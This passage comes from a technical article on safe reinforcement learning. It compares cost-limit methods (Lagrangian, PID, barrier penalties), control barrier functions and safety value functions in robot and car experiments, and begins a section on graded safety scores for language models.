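SARSA keeps its distance from the edge only because of those slips. If the share of random moves shrank gradually to zero, SARSA would end up on the edge path too, just as the one-dimensional agent's buffer disappeared without noise. Which policy is safer after training depends on whether the agent still slips. With the random moves switched off, the Q-learning agent never falls and arrives four moves sooner than the SARSA agent, but it would keep falling on a slippery floor.

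### What a cost limit permits

Safety Gym replaces the cliff with hazards that a robot may touch a limited number of times. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without experiencing them. In Stooke and colleagues' tasks, robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints move around an open floor. They earn a little reward for moving towards a goal and much more for reaching it, after which a new goal appears. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Hazards lie at random positions, often on the way to the goal, and touching one counts towards the limit without necessarily slowing the robot.

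The robot senses the hazards' positions through a coarse imitation of lidar, so it has information about its clearance even though clearance doesn't affect the cost. Under the usual limit of 25, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the robot is allowed to spend an average of 2.5% of its time in contact with hazards. The speed-limit tasks that Ji and colleagues added work similarly, except that the physical boundary is a speed.

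A designer can also set the limit as an average rate per step. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) converts a rate *c* into a discounted budget of c/(1 − γ). It sets *c* at one violation per 2,000 steps, which is 50 times stricter than 25 per 1,000. One network proposed actions that would earn reward, and a second edited them to reduce violations. Even with this strict budget, the agent earned a similar reward on some tasks to one trained without a safety limit, with a violation rate up to 200 times lower.

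*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) objects that the usual cost metric treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones equally. It proposes measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. A robot that clips 25 hazards for one step each scores 1 on this measure, and a robot that spends 25 steps crossing a single hazard scores 25, although both have the same total cost.

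### Why Lagrangian training swings around the limit

Lagrangian methods, the most common way to train under a cost limit *d*, repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its average cost, C.
2. Change the penalty weight λ to λ + K(C − d), or to zero if the result is negative. K is a learning rate.
3. Adjust the policy to increase (R − λC)/(1 + λ), where R is its average reward. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large λ from causing very large updates.

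Suppose the limit is 25, K is 0.01 and λ starts at zero. The agent first learns to collect reward with little regard for hazards, and its average cost over four successive batches is 65, 55, 40 and 25. λ rises to 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85, and stays at 0.85 for the last batch. The penalty is heaviest just as the cost reaches the limit, so the cost keeps falling. λ falls only while the cost is below the limit, so the penalty is at its lightest when the cost has climbed back to 25, and the cost overshoots again.

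Stooke and colleagues analyse this as a physical oscillator. Write θ for the policy's parameters, g for C − d and α for the learning rate of the weight. For a constraint that must hold exactly, continuous-time training follows

θ̈ + Aθ̇ + α g ∇g = 0

The last term acts like a spring that pulls the policy towards the limit, and the matrix A acts as friction. With too little friction, the policy swings past the limit many times before settling. Proofs that Lagrangian training converges have required the penalty weight to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

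Their remedy comes from the PID controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady:

λ = K_P × (current excess cost) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (latest increase in cost)

with λ never allowed below zero. An ordinary Lagrangian method has only the middle term. The first term adds friction. If K_P is also 0.01, the same four batches give weights of 0.80, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.85, so the penalty is heavier at the start and is already easing when the cost reaches the limit. The last term responds only when cost is rising, and can act before any violation.

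"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" (2020) reported the best results yet on Safety Gym, using a PID controller to adjust the weight of the cost penalty. With the four-legged robot, adding the proportional term damped the swings in cost at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Raising the integral gain, K_I, alone also removed the swings, but the robot earned less reward because the penalty weight jumped between extremes. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

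Because of these swings, how close an agent ends up to the limit depends partly on when training stops. Under the same scoring rule, an ordinary Lagrangian run produces a policy that breaks the limit if stopped at a peak and an overcautious one if stopped at a trough.

### Penalties that start before the limit

In a Lagrangian method, the weight starts to rise only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Several later methods use a penalty that gets steeper before that point. *P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) uses a "permeable" barrier that applies a small penalty on the safe side of the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives a capped bonus for unused budget. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a log barrier that becomes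 a straight line very close to the limit.

Write x for the expected cost minus the limit, so that a negative x is unused budget. (Dey and colleagues also multiply it by 1 − γ.) Before any weighting, the penalties are:

| Method | Penalty | Slope at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dey and colleagues | (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)) | 1/2 |
| Hazra and colleagues | x when over the limit, α(exp(x/α) − 1) when under it | 1 |
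| Yang and colleagues | −(1/τ) ln(−x) up to x = −1/τ², then a straight line | τ |

All three bonuses flatten out well inside the limit. Hazra and colleagues explain this choice with the example of a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If the bonus kept growing with distance from the limit, the robot might stay well away from the water and never reach the rock. The linear bonus in the one-dimensional example had the same effect.

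#### Where the penalties leave the policy

An agent stops where the penalty's slope matches the reward it could earn from one more unit of cost. Call that reward λ\*, and let η be the weight on Hazra and colleagues' penalty. If λ\* is constant, the agent settles at

x = −α ln(η/λ\*)

With α = 0.5 and a weight η ten times the multiplier λ\*, the agent stays about 1.15 units of cost below the limit, a small buffer when the limit is 25. The paper's first theorem states that the method has the same solution as the hard limit whenever η is at least as large as λ\*. In this simple case, the solutions match only when η equals λ\*, because a larger weight keeps the agent strictly below the limit.

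As expected, α = 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations on two speed-limit tasks, while 0.5 gave the best compliance. Values above 0.5 brought no significant further improvement. The method had the lowest violations overall across all the speed-limit tasks and in a separate suite where robots circle near boundaries or gather objects. On navigation tasks, with α = 0.1, it did slightly worse than the best rival. Because α changed from one suite to the next, some of the method's success may reflect tuning.

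Dey and colleagues' method should end up with a cost at the limit. After each round, it changes the penalty's weight χ by a learning rate times the excess cost. Lagrangian methods set λ by the same rule, under which χ settles at a positive value only when the cost equals the limit. (The printed objective omits χ, though the algorithm updates it.) The early penalty can smooth the approach to the limit without leaving a permanent buffer.

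Their results fit this. They trained agents on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25 and tested each trained policy on 128 episodes. On six tasks, the average cost was between 22 and 27. The table lists reward, then cost, for those six.

| Task | Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | Log barrier (IPO) | Dey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 675, 17 | 706, 25 | 734, 32 | 728, 25 |
| Car, circling | 1223, 22 | 1262, 27 | 1276, 41 | 1275, 25 |
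| Point, reaching goals | 15, 20 | 8.4, 34 | 22, 37 | 12, 27 |
| Car, reaching goals | 14, 21 | 5.3, 26 | 24, 42 | 15, 22 |
| Point, pressing buttons | 4.2, 26 | 0.7, 23 | 12, 77 | 3.8, 24 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 0.7, 41 | −1.0, 39 | 6.6, 143 | −0.2, 24 |

Agents trained with the log barrier exceeded the limit on every task in the table, although theory predicts that they should stay inside it, as the agent did in the one-dimensional example. Dey and colleagues point out that the method assumes a policy that already meets the limit at the start of training, which is unrealistic. Agents trained with the PID method also exceeded the limit on four of the six tasks. Dey and colleagues kept each algorithm's settings the same across tasks, which may have put the PID method at a disadvantage, since they describe it as hard to tune.

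In one of the two remaining tasks, in which a four-legged robot runs, Dey and colleagues' method produced a policy that was more cautious than the budget required. It earned a reward of 992 at a cost of 4.4, while the log barrier earned 1,175 at a cost of 54. An agent that chose between these policies at random, using the log-barrier one on 41% of episodes, would earn about 1,067 on average, about 8% more than Dey and colleagues' method, at an average cost just under the budget of 25.

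#### A bonus for being near the limit

Yang and colleagues' barrier on its own would leave a gap of 1/(τλ\*) below the limit, provided λ\* is no greater than τ. A larger τ should therefore raise both reward and cost, and they observed both effects. But they also add a second term, an "intrinsic reward" for exploring near the limit. It is the product of two factors:

σ(α₁d − α₂|x|) × Softmax(β |A_c| / ((1 − γ) max(|x|, ε)))

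Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, A_c is how much an action raises or lowers the expected future cost, and ε is a tiny constant. The first factor is largest when x is zero and falls equally on both sides, so with a limit of 250, it is the same for a policy with an expected cost of 260 as for one with 240. The second factor uses the absolute value of A_c, so it is the same whether an action raises or lowers the expected future cost by a given amount.

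Yang and colleagues write that the bonus encourages behaviour likely to stay within the limit and doesn't reward unsafe deviations. The formula alone doesn't ensure either. It rewards being near the limit, and only the barrier distinguishes the safe side from the unsafe one. Yang, Wang and colleagues released an earlier version in 2025, in which the first factor was σ(α(δ + x)), which keeps growing as the policy goes further over budget. They wrote there that the bonus applies only when the policy is reducing its cost, but the formula contains no such condition.

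They tested the method on robots with speed limits, setting each cost limit at half the cost incurred by an agent trained without constraints. The table gives the average reward over six training runs, then the cost over the same runs with its 95% confidence interval.

| Robot | Cost limit | Yang and colleagues | Augmented Lagrangian | Ordinary Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1342, 239 ± 3 | 1150, 249 ± 4 | 1307, 259 ± 40 |
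| Walker | 333 | 3572, 313 ± 18 | 2798, 336 ± 8 | 2785, 295 ± 61 |
| Ant | 465 | 3752, 449 ± 8 | 3469, 460 ± 4 | 3444, 467 ± 110 |
| Half-cheetah | 450 | 3747, 432 ± 16 | 3373, 449 ± 4 | 3303, 515 ± 294 |

The new method used 94–97% of its budget on every robot, and its costs varied much less between runs than those of the ordinary Lagrangian method. The bonus may not be the reason its policies stayed near the limit, because the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty and has no such bonus, came even closer. That method earned less reward despite finishing nearer the limit.

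#### The missing comparison

All these methods reshape the penalty on a policy's overall expected cost without changing the cost of each step. The buffers they create are therefore unused parts of the safety budget, whereas barrier filters keep a machine physically away from an edge.

Direct comparisons of pass/fail and distance-based costs are scarce. A controlled comparison would use the same robot, hazards and algorithm, change only how each step's cost is calculated, and record the closest approach in every episode. It would also need to adjust the budget, because a limit of 25 allows different behaviour when the cost grows with depth or closeness than when it counts unsafe steps. Without such experiments, the prediction that a steep enough distance-based cost keeps a robot further from hazards than a pass/fail cost does rests mainly on theory in this setting.

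### Training an agent to use its whole budget

Fan and colleagues treat unused budget as a fault to correct. They proved that the best permitted policy uses its whole budget when the task conflicts with the limit, and they built their boundary-seeking method to reach that point. One part of each update raises reward in directions that, to a first approximation, leave cost unchanged. The other part moves the expected cost towards the limit, reducing it when the policy is over budget and increasing it when the policy is under.

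They show that the result is equivalent to a Lagrangian update with the weight

λ = ⟨g_r, g_c⟩/‖g_c‖² + η(C − d)/‖g_c‖

where g_r and g_c are the gradients of reward and cost, η sets the strength of the pull, and a tiny stabilising constant is left out. This weight can be negative. If the first term is 0.2, the cost gradient has length 1, η is 0.1 and the policy has 10 units of budget left, λ is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. In effect, the agent then earns 0.8 points for each extra unit of cost. An ordinary Lagrangian weight stops at zero, so an agent with budget to spare simply pursues reward and incurs more cost only if the task makes that worthwhile.

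The difference matters when the task doesn't conflict with the limit. If a delivery robot's best route runs nowhere near the stairs, a Lagrangian method leaves the robot on that route. The boundary-seeking method would push it towards more violations until it had used up its allowance, even if it made fewer deliveries as a result. Fan and colleagues' theorem excludes such tasks, but a designer may not know in advance whether a new task is one of them.

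They compared their boundary-seeking method with CRPO and ESPO on SafetyPointGoal1, in which a point robot moves between goals among hazards. CRPO improves reward when the policy is within its cost limit and reduces cost when it is not. ESPO adjusts each update according to how much the reward and cost gradients conflict. Both settled at costs well below the limit. The boundary-seeking method kept its cost near the limit and earned the highest reward.

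This is direct evidence that trained policies can stop short of a limit that the best policy would reach, but it comes from a single task. Fan and colleagues present the results only as curves and caution that they don't establish a general ranking. Their measure of success, |C − d|, gives the same score to a policy 5 units over the limit as to one 5 units under it.

Dey and colleagues' results on a version of the same task suggest that methods don't typically stay well below the cost limit. Of their nine methods, only the ordinary Lagrangian one finished clearly below the limit of 25, with a cost of 20 and a reward of 15. Finishing near the limit didn't guarantee a high reward. Two other methods each had a cost of 28, but one earned a reward of 18 and the other 6.2.

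### Caution learned too early

An agent can also become conservative because it is penalized heavily before it has learned to avoid hazards. Suppose a robot earns 5 points for reaching a goal beyond a hazard and loses 20 if it touches the hazard. At first it touches the hazard on four attempts in ten, so an attempt is worth 5 − 8 = −3 points on average, and the robot learns to stay where it is. With practice it might touch the hazard on only one attempt in twenty, which would make an attempt worth 4 points, but it never gets that practice because it has stopped trying. An initial penalty of 10 would have made the early attempts worth 1 point each on average.

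*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) argues that heavy penalties for early violations can trap agents in this way, by discouraging them from exploring risky regions where the reward is high. Under a pass/fail score, such an agent may stay far from every hazard even though the best policy would pass close by. Its distance results from what happened early in training, but a designer could easily mistake it for a sign that the score rewards distance. Dey and colleagues' method makes this trap less likely by starting with a low penalty weight and raising it as violations occur.

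Their button-pressing task with a car shows that an agent can meet a cost limit while achieving little. Only two of the nine methods kept the average cost within 25, and both earned negative rewards, −0.2 and −1.9. A method that repeatedly projects its policy back towards the limit earned a reward of 21 but incurred a cost of 275. If a parked car incurs no cost, an agent that used this policy on one episode in eleven and stayed parked on the other ten would average a reward of 1.9 at a cost of exactly 25. It would beat both compliant methods without having learned to avoid anything. The compliant agents used nearly all their budgets, so measuring unspent budget wouldn't have revealed their poor performance. The results don't show whether early penalties caused it.

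*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* proposes giving the agent information about danger instead of changing the penalty. A separate model learns to estimate how close each state is to unsafe ones, and the policy receives this estimate as an extra input. The estimate helps the agent tell risky states from safe ones, but the agent earns no reward for distance. The model trains on the agent's full history, including data from earlier policies. A version trained only on the current policy's experience also improved on the basic algorithm, but by less. The paper attributes the difference to the wider range of states in the full history and to estimates that don't shift every time the policy changes.

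## Barrier functions and look-ahead safety values, in simulation and on robots

The costs in those experiments depend on a robot's current position, which can be misleading if the robot is moving. Suppose the delivery robot is 2 metres from the yellow line and driving straight at it, with no room to turn and brakes that slow it by at most 2 m/s each second. At 2 m/s it needs 1 metre to stop, so it can stop a metre short of the line. At 3 m/s it needs 2.25 metres, so it will end up at least 25 centimetres over the line however hard it brakes. A score based on current distance from the line is 2 in both cases.

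The same thing happens to cars. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, used more than 300 test drives to estimate the states from which a car on a slippery road can no longer avoid a stationary obstacle. As the car's speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, this region grew, mainly along the road in front of the obstacle. On a road that slippery, a car needs about 17 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 38 metres from 15 m/s.

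### The worst margin still to come

A safety value function gives the smallest margin an agent will have from a given state onward if it acts as safely as possible. For the delivery robot, the value is +1 at 2 m/s and −0.25 at 3 m/s. A positive value means that the robot can stay legal from now on. A negative value means that a violation is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet, and its size is the depth of the shallowest violation still possible.

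The value doesn't predict what the robot will do. The slower robot has a value of +1 but will cross the line in one second if it doesn't brake. Some researchers instead calculate the worst future margin under a particular policy, which predicts whether that policy will break the rule.

Writing g(x) for the present margin and x′ for the next state, the safety value satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over actions of V(x′) }

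The equation takes the smaller of two margins instead of adding them, so a state with a low margin lowers the value of every state that leads unavoidably to it.

However, the equation has too many solutions. A robot parked 2 metres from the line stays in the same state, so the equation becomes V = min{2, V}. The right answer, 2, satisfies it, but so does −100, and a learner that started with −100 would never correct it. In 2019, Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted version, which Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, both take as their starting point:

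V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over actions of V(x′) }

For the parked robot, the only solution is now 2. Chen and colleagues note that γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

The discount can also give a positive value to a state that cannot avoid violation, because it mixes in the present margin at every step. Suppose the robot approaching at 3 m/s updates its value ten times a second. The true value is −0.25. With γ = 0.99 the equation gives −0.13, and with γ = 0.9 it gives +0.66, which wrongly marks the robot as safe. Researchers therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) instead multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with delay, so no margin changes sign. The size of the value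 then depends on both how bad the worst moment is and when it comes.

### Limiting the speed of approach

A control barrier function, h, is positive in the safe set, and the robot may take only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If h is the clearance in metres, the robot may approach the line at no more than α times its present clearance. A robot that always approaches at the limit has a clearance of h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, where h₀ is its starting clearance. For a start at 2 metres:

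| | α = 1 per second | α = 0.2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest permitted approach at the start | 2 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| Clearance after 3 seconds at the limit | 0.10 m | 1.10 m |
| Time to come within 1 cm of the line | 5.3 s | 26 s |

If the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, a safety filter replaces it with the nearest action that doesn't. Suppose the robot is half a metre from the line with α = 1, and its policy proposes moving at 0.8 m/s along the line and 0.9 m/s towards it. The filter cuts the speed towards the line to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

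The condition doesn't discourage the robot from staying close to the line. One centimetre away, it can stand still or drive along the line at any speed. If its shortest route runs beside the line, it will approach more and more slowly and then stay close, but it may never come near if its task lies elsewhere. The task reward therefore determines where the robot settles, and α only affects how quickly it can get there. A designer who wants 30 centimetres of clearance has to define h as the clearance in metres minus 0.3.

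The filter also works only if the robot can always stay within its speed limit. With α = 1, a robot moving at 3 m/s when it is 2 metres from the line would have to slow to 2 m/s instantly. Even a robot that starts exactly at the limit must then brake at α times its speed, which in this case is 2 m/s², the most its brakes can supply. With α = 2, the robot could approach at 4 m/s from the same distance but would need brakes four times as strong. A safety value function already accounts for the brakes, and Rao and colleagues describe several methods that use a precomputed one as the barrier.

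### Four uses of one barrier

While a run-time filter is operating, it corrects the robot's actions, but the policy may keep choosing actions that would cross the boundary without the filter. Rao and colleagues warn that this causes erratic, jittery corrections, which are especially undesirable when a person shares control of the machine.

A designer can instead use the filter during training and then remove it. This prevents accidents while the policy learns, but the policy never experiences the collisions the filter prevented, so it may not learn to avoid them.

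A barrier can also supply a reward term. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, penalise a proposed velocity v for breaking the barrier condition and for differing from the filter's correction, v_safe:

min(dh/dt + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

With σ = 0.5, the robot that proposed approaching at 0.9 m/s when the limit was 0.5 would score −0.87. A robot parked 1 centimetre from the line would score 0, the same as one parked in the mail room. The term penalises approaching too fast but doesn't reward distance. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier barrier-inspired reward, from a 2024 paper by Nilaksh and colleagues, that was meant to reduce unsafe exploration. They object that such rewards leave the policy to discover safer actions by itself, which slows training.

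The last option is to maximise the safety value alone. Such a policy would make no deliveries, but it could take over as a backup when the safety value gets low.

### What happens without the filter

Yang and colleagues compared these uses in a simulation where an agent had to reach a goal in a square arena without hitting round obstacles or walls. They trained four policies and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the success rates.

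| Safety method in training | Tested with a filter | Tested without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter depended on it completely. Without the filter, it did worse than the policy trained with no barrier, which had experienced collisions. The reward term accounted for nearly all the safety that remained without a filter, and the difference between 91.9% and 92.7% could easily be chance. With random disturbances added to the agent's motion, the gap widened to 87.6% against 91.7%, which suggests that training with both the filter and the reward term helped the policy cope with noise.

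The policy trained without a barrier may have crashed so often because its collision penalty was too small. Every agent lost 1 point for a collision and could earn up to 20 points a step for progress, while the barrier term had a weight of 100. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a barrier penalty works better than a pass/fail one of similar strength.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran them without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre risers. With a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on these stairs and stumbled. For the stairs, h was the distance from the moving foot to the next riser. The researchers plot h for the obstacle course but don't report the distribution of the robot's closest approaches, so the tests don't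 show how much clearance it usually kept. They consider it an advantage that their method lets the policy go closer to the boundaries while exploring.

#### Taking the filter away gradually

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, had a wheeled robot steer around one obstacle to a goal. The robot earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for hitting the obstacle. Collisions didn't end the episode, so a robot that stayed inside the obstacle kept losing points. The researchers repeated the training with ten random seeds.

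As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with a filter reached the goal with the filter on and drove through the obstacle with the filter off. Its estimates of future reward were high even for positions inside the obstacle. Because the filter had always steered it away from the obstacle, the policy had learned only which direction the goal was in.

Another policy trained with a filter whose influence was gradually reduced to zero by the end of training. It first learned to reach the goal, then to avoid the obstacle by itself. It also learned to drive out of the obstacle after a collision, which a policy with a permanent filter could never have practised.

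This experiment also gives a rough measure of how close the robot came to the obstacle. Each had a radius of 20 centimetres, and the filter acted only when their centres were within 45 centimetres of each other, which left at most 5 centimetres of clearance. By the end of training, the policy with the fading filter rarely came that close. The researchers then ran one learned policy from each method on a real four-wheeled robot, without a filter, from ten starting positions. The robot's paths closely matched those in simulation.

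The policy that Guerrier and colleagues trained with only a barrier reward learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle, although a similar reward had worked well for Yang and colleagues. The task may explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues rewarded every step towards the goal, while Guerrier and colleagues rewarded only arrival, and their basic learner failed to reach the goal even without a barrier reward. Their printed reward formula also lacks a minus sign, so if the code matched it, the robot would have been rewarded for disagreeing with the filter.

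### Look-ahead values in training

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a policy learns better from a safety value than from the present margin. Their simulated car had to steer around an obstacle at 40 metres and return to its lane. The margin combined clearance from the obstacle with the car's stability, because a swerve that avoids a collision can still cause a skid. One policy's cost depended on the learned safety value and the other's on the present margin. Both costs were zero on the safe side of the boundary, so neither rewarded extra clearance.

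Across ten random seeds, neither policy hit the obstacle. The policy trained on the safety value completed the whole manoeuvre every time, while the one trained on the present margin did so 70% of the time. The lowest safety value averaged 0.019 for the first policy and 0.001 for the second (with signs reversed so that positive is safe). The policy trained on the present margin therefore came almost to the point where a violation becomes unavoidable. The safety values combine two rescaled margins, so they can't be read as metres.

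The researchers also tested the first policy against a conventional planner and controller in a real car, at about 15 m/s on a slippery track with electronic stability control off. The formula for the obstacle margin, which treats the car and obstacle as 3-metre-wide rectangles, gives a closest approach of about 1.15 metres for the learned policy and 1.04 metres for the conventional system. The learned policy also steered more gently, with a peak steering angle of 5 degrees instead of 11. It used the safety value only in training and had no run-time filter. This was a single comparison, so it shows that the policy can work on a real car but not how reliably.

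#### A safety value as a cap on reward

Rao and colleagues combine task and safety more directly. In their method, the value of an action is roughly the smaller of two numbers, the future task reward and K times the policy's worst future margin. If the margin is small, it caps the value, and the agent gains by keeping further away. Once the cap exceeds any task reward that the agent could earn, extra clearance earns nothing. The method thus works like a saturating margin, which levels off no later than

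(2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) K)

where R_max is the largest reward in one step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, this is 1 metre for K = 100 and 10 centimetres for K = 1,000. A larger K therefore lets the agent go closer to the boundary and lose less task reward. Rao and colleagues recommend setting K as high as is practical, although very large values can make training unstable. They prove that the method converges to a safe policy in small problems under certain assumptions, but the guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

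Rao and colleagues compared a neural version against a policy with a run-time filter on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. The neural version earned more reward than the filtered policy on ten of them, and its average cost per run never exceeded 0.03. On the one-legged hopper, it earned 3,267 points and the filtered policy 1,170. On one of the walking tasks with a speed limit, the filtered policy earned less than a third as much and had a higher cost, 0.35 against 0.01. Rao and colleagues report costs and rewards but not how close the robots came to their limits, and they ran no hardware tests.

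### Do barriers make robots too cautious?

The hopper result illustrates a common objection that barriers reduce performance too much. Yang and colleagues attribute some of this to policies that don't account for the filter correcting them. A filter can also stop a robot completely. If the goal is directly behind a pillar, the policy keeps commanding the robot to drive straight ahead, and the filter reduces its speed towards zero without steering it around the pillar. The robot ends up beside the pillar, close to the boundary, and never reaches the goal. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists such deadlocks as an open problem, along with situations in which no available action satisfies the barrier condition.

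#### Raising α

The simplest response is to raise α. Going from 2 metres to 10 centimetres takes 15 seconds at α = 0.2 and 3 seconds at α = 1. A higher α needs stronger brakes and leaves less time to notice a mistake, so a low value might seem safer.

But a low α only delays a violation caused by a steady error. Suppose the robot's sensors overestimate its clearance by 20 centimetres and its task pulls it towards the line. Whatever α is, the robot will approach a measured clearance of zero, which is 20 centimetres over the line. Starting from a measured 2 metres, it can cross the line after 2.3 seconds at α = 1 and after 11.5 seconds at α = 0.2.

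Against drift, a low α is actually worse. Suppose the sensors are accurate, but a sloping floor pushes the robot towards the line at w metres per second and the filter doesn't account for it. Once the robot is over the line, the filter makes it retreat at α times the depth of the violation. It settles where the retreat cancels the drift:

depth over the line = w/α

With a drift of 1 centimetre per second, the robot ends up 1 centimetre over the line at α = 1 and 5 centimetres over at α = 0.2. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' guarantee for simulations with time steps of length Δt allows h to fall as far as μ/(αΔt) below zero, where μ is the largest approximation error in one step. A designer who expects such errors can compensate by moving the barrier back by more than the resulting violation, though this reduces task performance somewhat.

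#### Steering instead of slowing

Another response is to limit speed towards the line but not along it, as the basic filter already does. Guerrier and colleagues go further by making the filter penalize changes in forward speed far more than changes in turning rate. The robot then usually steers around an obstacle without slowing much, but can still brake if it can't turn sharply enough.

This depends on knowing which way the boundary runs. If the robot drives at 1 m/s parallel to where it thinks the line runs, but is wrong by 5 degrees, it may drift towards the line at almost 9 centimetres per second without the filter intervening. By the same formula, it would settle about 9 centimetres past the line at α = 1 and 44 centimetres past it at α = 0.2.

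#### Learning the barrier

A designer may not know the robot's dynamics well enough to write a good barrier, and an overcautious guess keeps the robot out of space it could safely use. A neural network can learn a barrier from data, but its boundary will be approximate. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) describes barriers trained on recordings of safe and unsafe behaviour. In one navigation task, Tabbara and Sibai labelled states inside the obstacle as unsafe and states at least 3 units outside it as safe, and left out the states in between. The network could therefore place its boundary anywhere in that band, and a robot whose task drew it towards the obstacle could settle in the band.

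Their method also lowers the barrier's value in states unlike those in the recordings, so that the filter keeps the robot in states where the filter is most reliable. This caution is deliberate and reflects uncertainty about the model rather than the hazard. They report that the method improved safety with little effect on task performance.

If the system is random, the barrier condition may hold only on average. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the barrier and a model of the system, and require the expected value of h after each step to be at least κ times its present value. They also give an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set. Suppose h starts at 0.8, κ is 0.99, the random variation in h has a standard deviation of at most 0.05 a step,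 and h never falls more than 0.2 below its expected value. An earlier bound that they build on then puts the probability of leaving the safe set at no more than 1.1% over 10 steps, but no more than 47% over 50. The true risk may be much lower, but the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful.

Chen and colleagues measured how well learned safety values transfer from simulation to a real humanoid. They kept the robot's policy fixed and trained networks to predict its worst future margin, either for balance alone or for balance and collisions together. The discounted Bellman equation carries information about a fall only one step backward per update, so they also tried a method that looks ahead a random number of steps, about 100 on average. In the table, warning time is the share of the time before a violation during which the network predicted it. The miss rate is the share of states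 the network classified as safe among those that led to a violation.

| Test | Warning time, one step | Warning time, many steps | Miss rate, one step | Miss rate, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, simulated | 22% | 99.98% | 49% | 0.2% |
| Collisions, simulated | 23% | 99% | 60% | 6% |
| Balance, real robot | 62% | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| Collisions, real robot | 14% | 74% | 72% | 31% |

Looking further ahead helped greatly in simulation but less on the real robot. In the balance test, where the researchers pushed the robot, looking only about two steps ahead worked slightly better than looking 100 steps ahead, with 84% of the warning time and a miss rate of 19%. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy readings from the robot's own sensors make distant predictions unreliable. The longer look-ahead still worked better in the collision test, where a motion-capture system tracked thrown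 balls that followed smooth paths. Even so, a filter that intervened only when the predicted margin was negative would have done nothing in 31% of the states that led to a violation.

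## Training experiments on language models with graded safety scores

The margins in the robot experiments had a physical meaning, even when a network predicted them badly. A language model's answer has no physical position, so nobody can measure how far it is from breaking a rule. Developers who want a graded safety score have to get it from another model, and what that score represents determines what kind of distance the trained system learns to keep.

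### What stands in for distance

One substitute for distance from violation is a severity grade, where a judge model reads the answer alongside a written policy and rates how serious any violation is. Another is the probability that the answer is unsafe, as estimated by a classifier trained on labelled examples. This measures confidence rather than severity. A classifier may assign a 99% probability to a petty insult that breaks a rule against insults, but only 50% to an answer that could help someone make a weapon.

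A learned cost draws on both ideas. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators label each answer safe or harmful. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. The annotators also ranked answers to the same prompt by how harmful they were. A cost model then learned to give each answer a number C that fits both kinds of judgement:

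probability that the answer is harmful = σ(C)

probability that answer A is more harmful than answer B = σ(C_A − C_B)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The cutoff is at C = 0, where the model assigns the two labels equal probability. A cost of −3 means about a 5% chance that the answer is harmful. Cost and margin have opposite signs, so the margin is −C.

The cost models classified answers as above or below the cutoff more accurately than they ranked them by harm. Over three rounds of training, they matched the safe-or-harmful label for 85–96% of test answers but ranked only 74–76% of pairs correctly. Rewarding distance from the cutoff therefore relies on the less accurate part of the score. The annotators agreed with each other about safety only 67% of the time.

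*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) also treats ranking answers by severity as a separate skill. It compares how often various models pick the safer of two answers. The only model trained for such comparisons did best by a wide margin, mainly because its training data included examples of differing severity. The same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of answers.

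### Limiting the average cost

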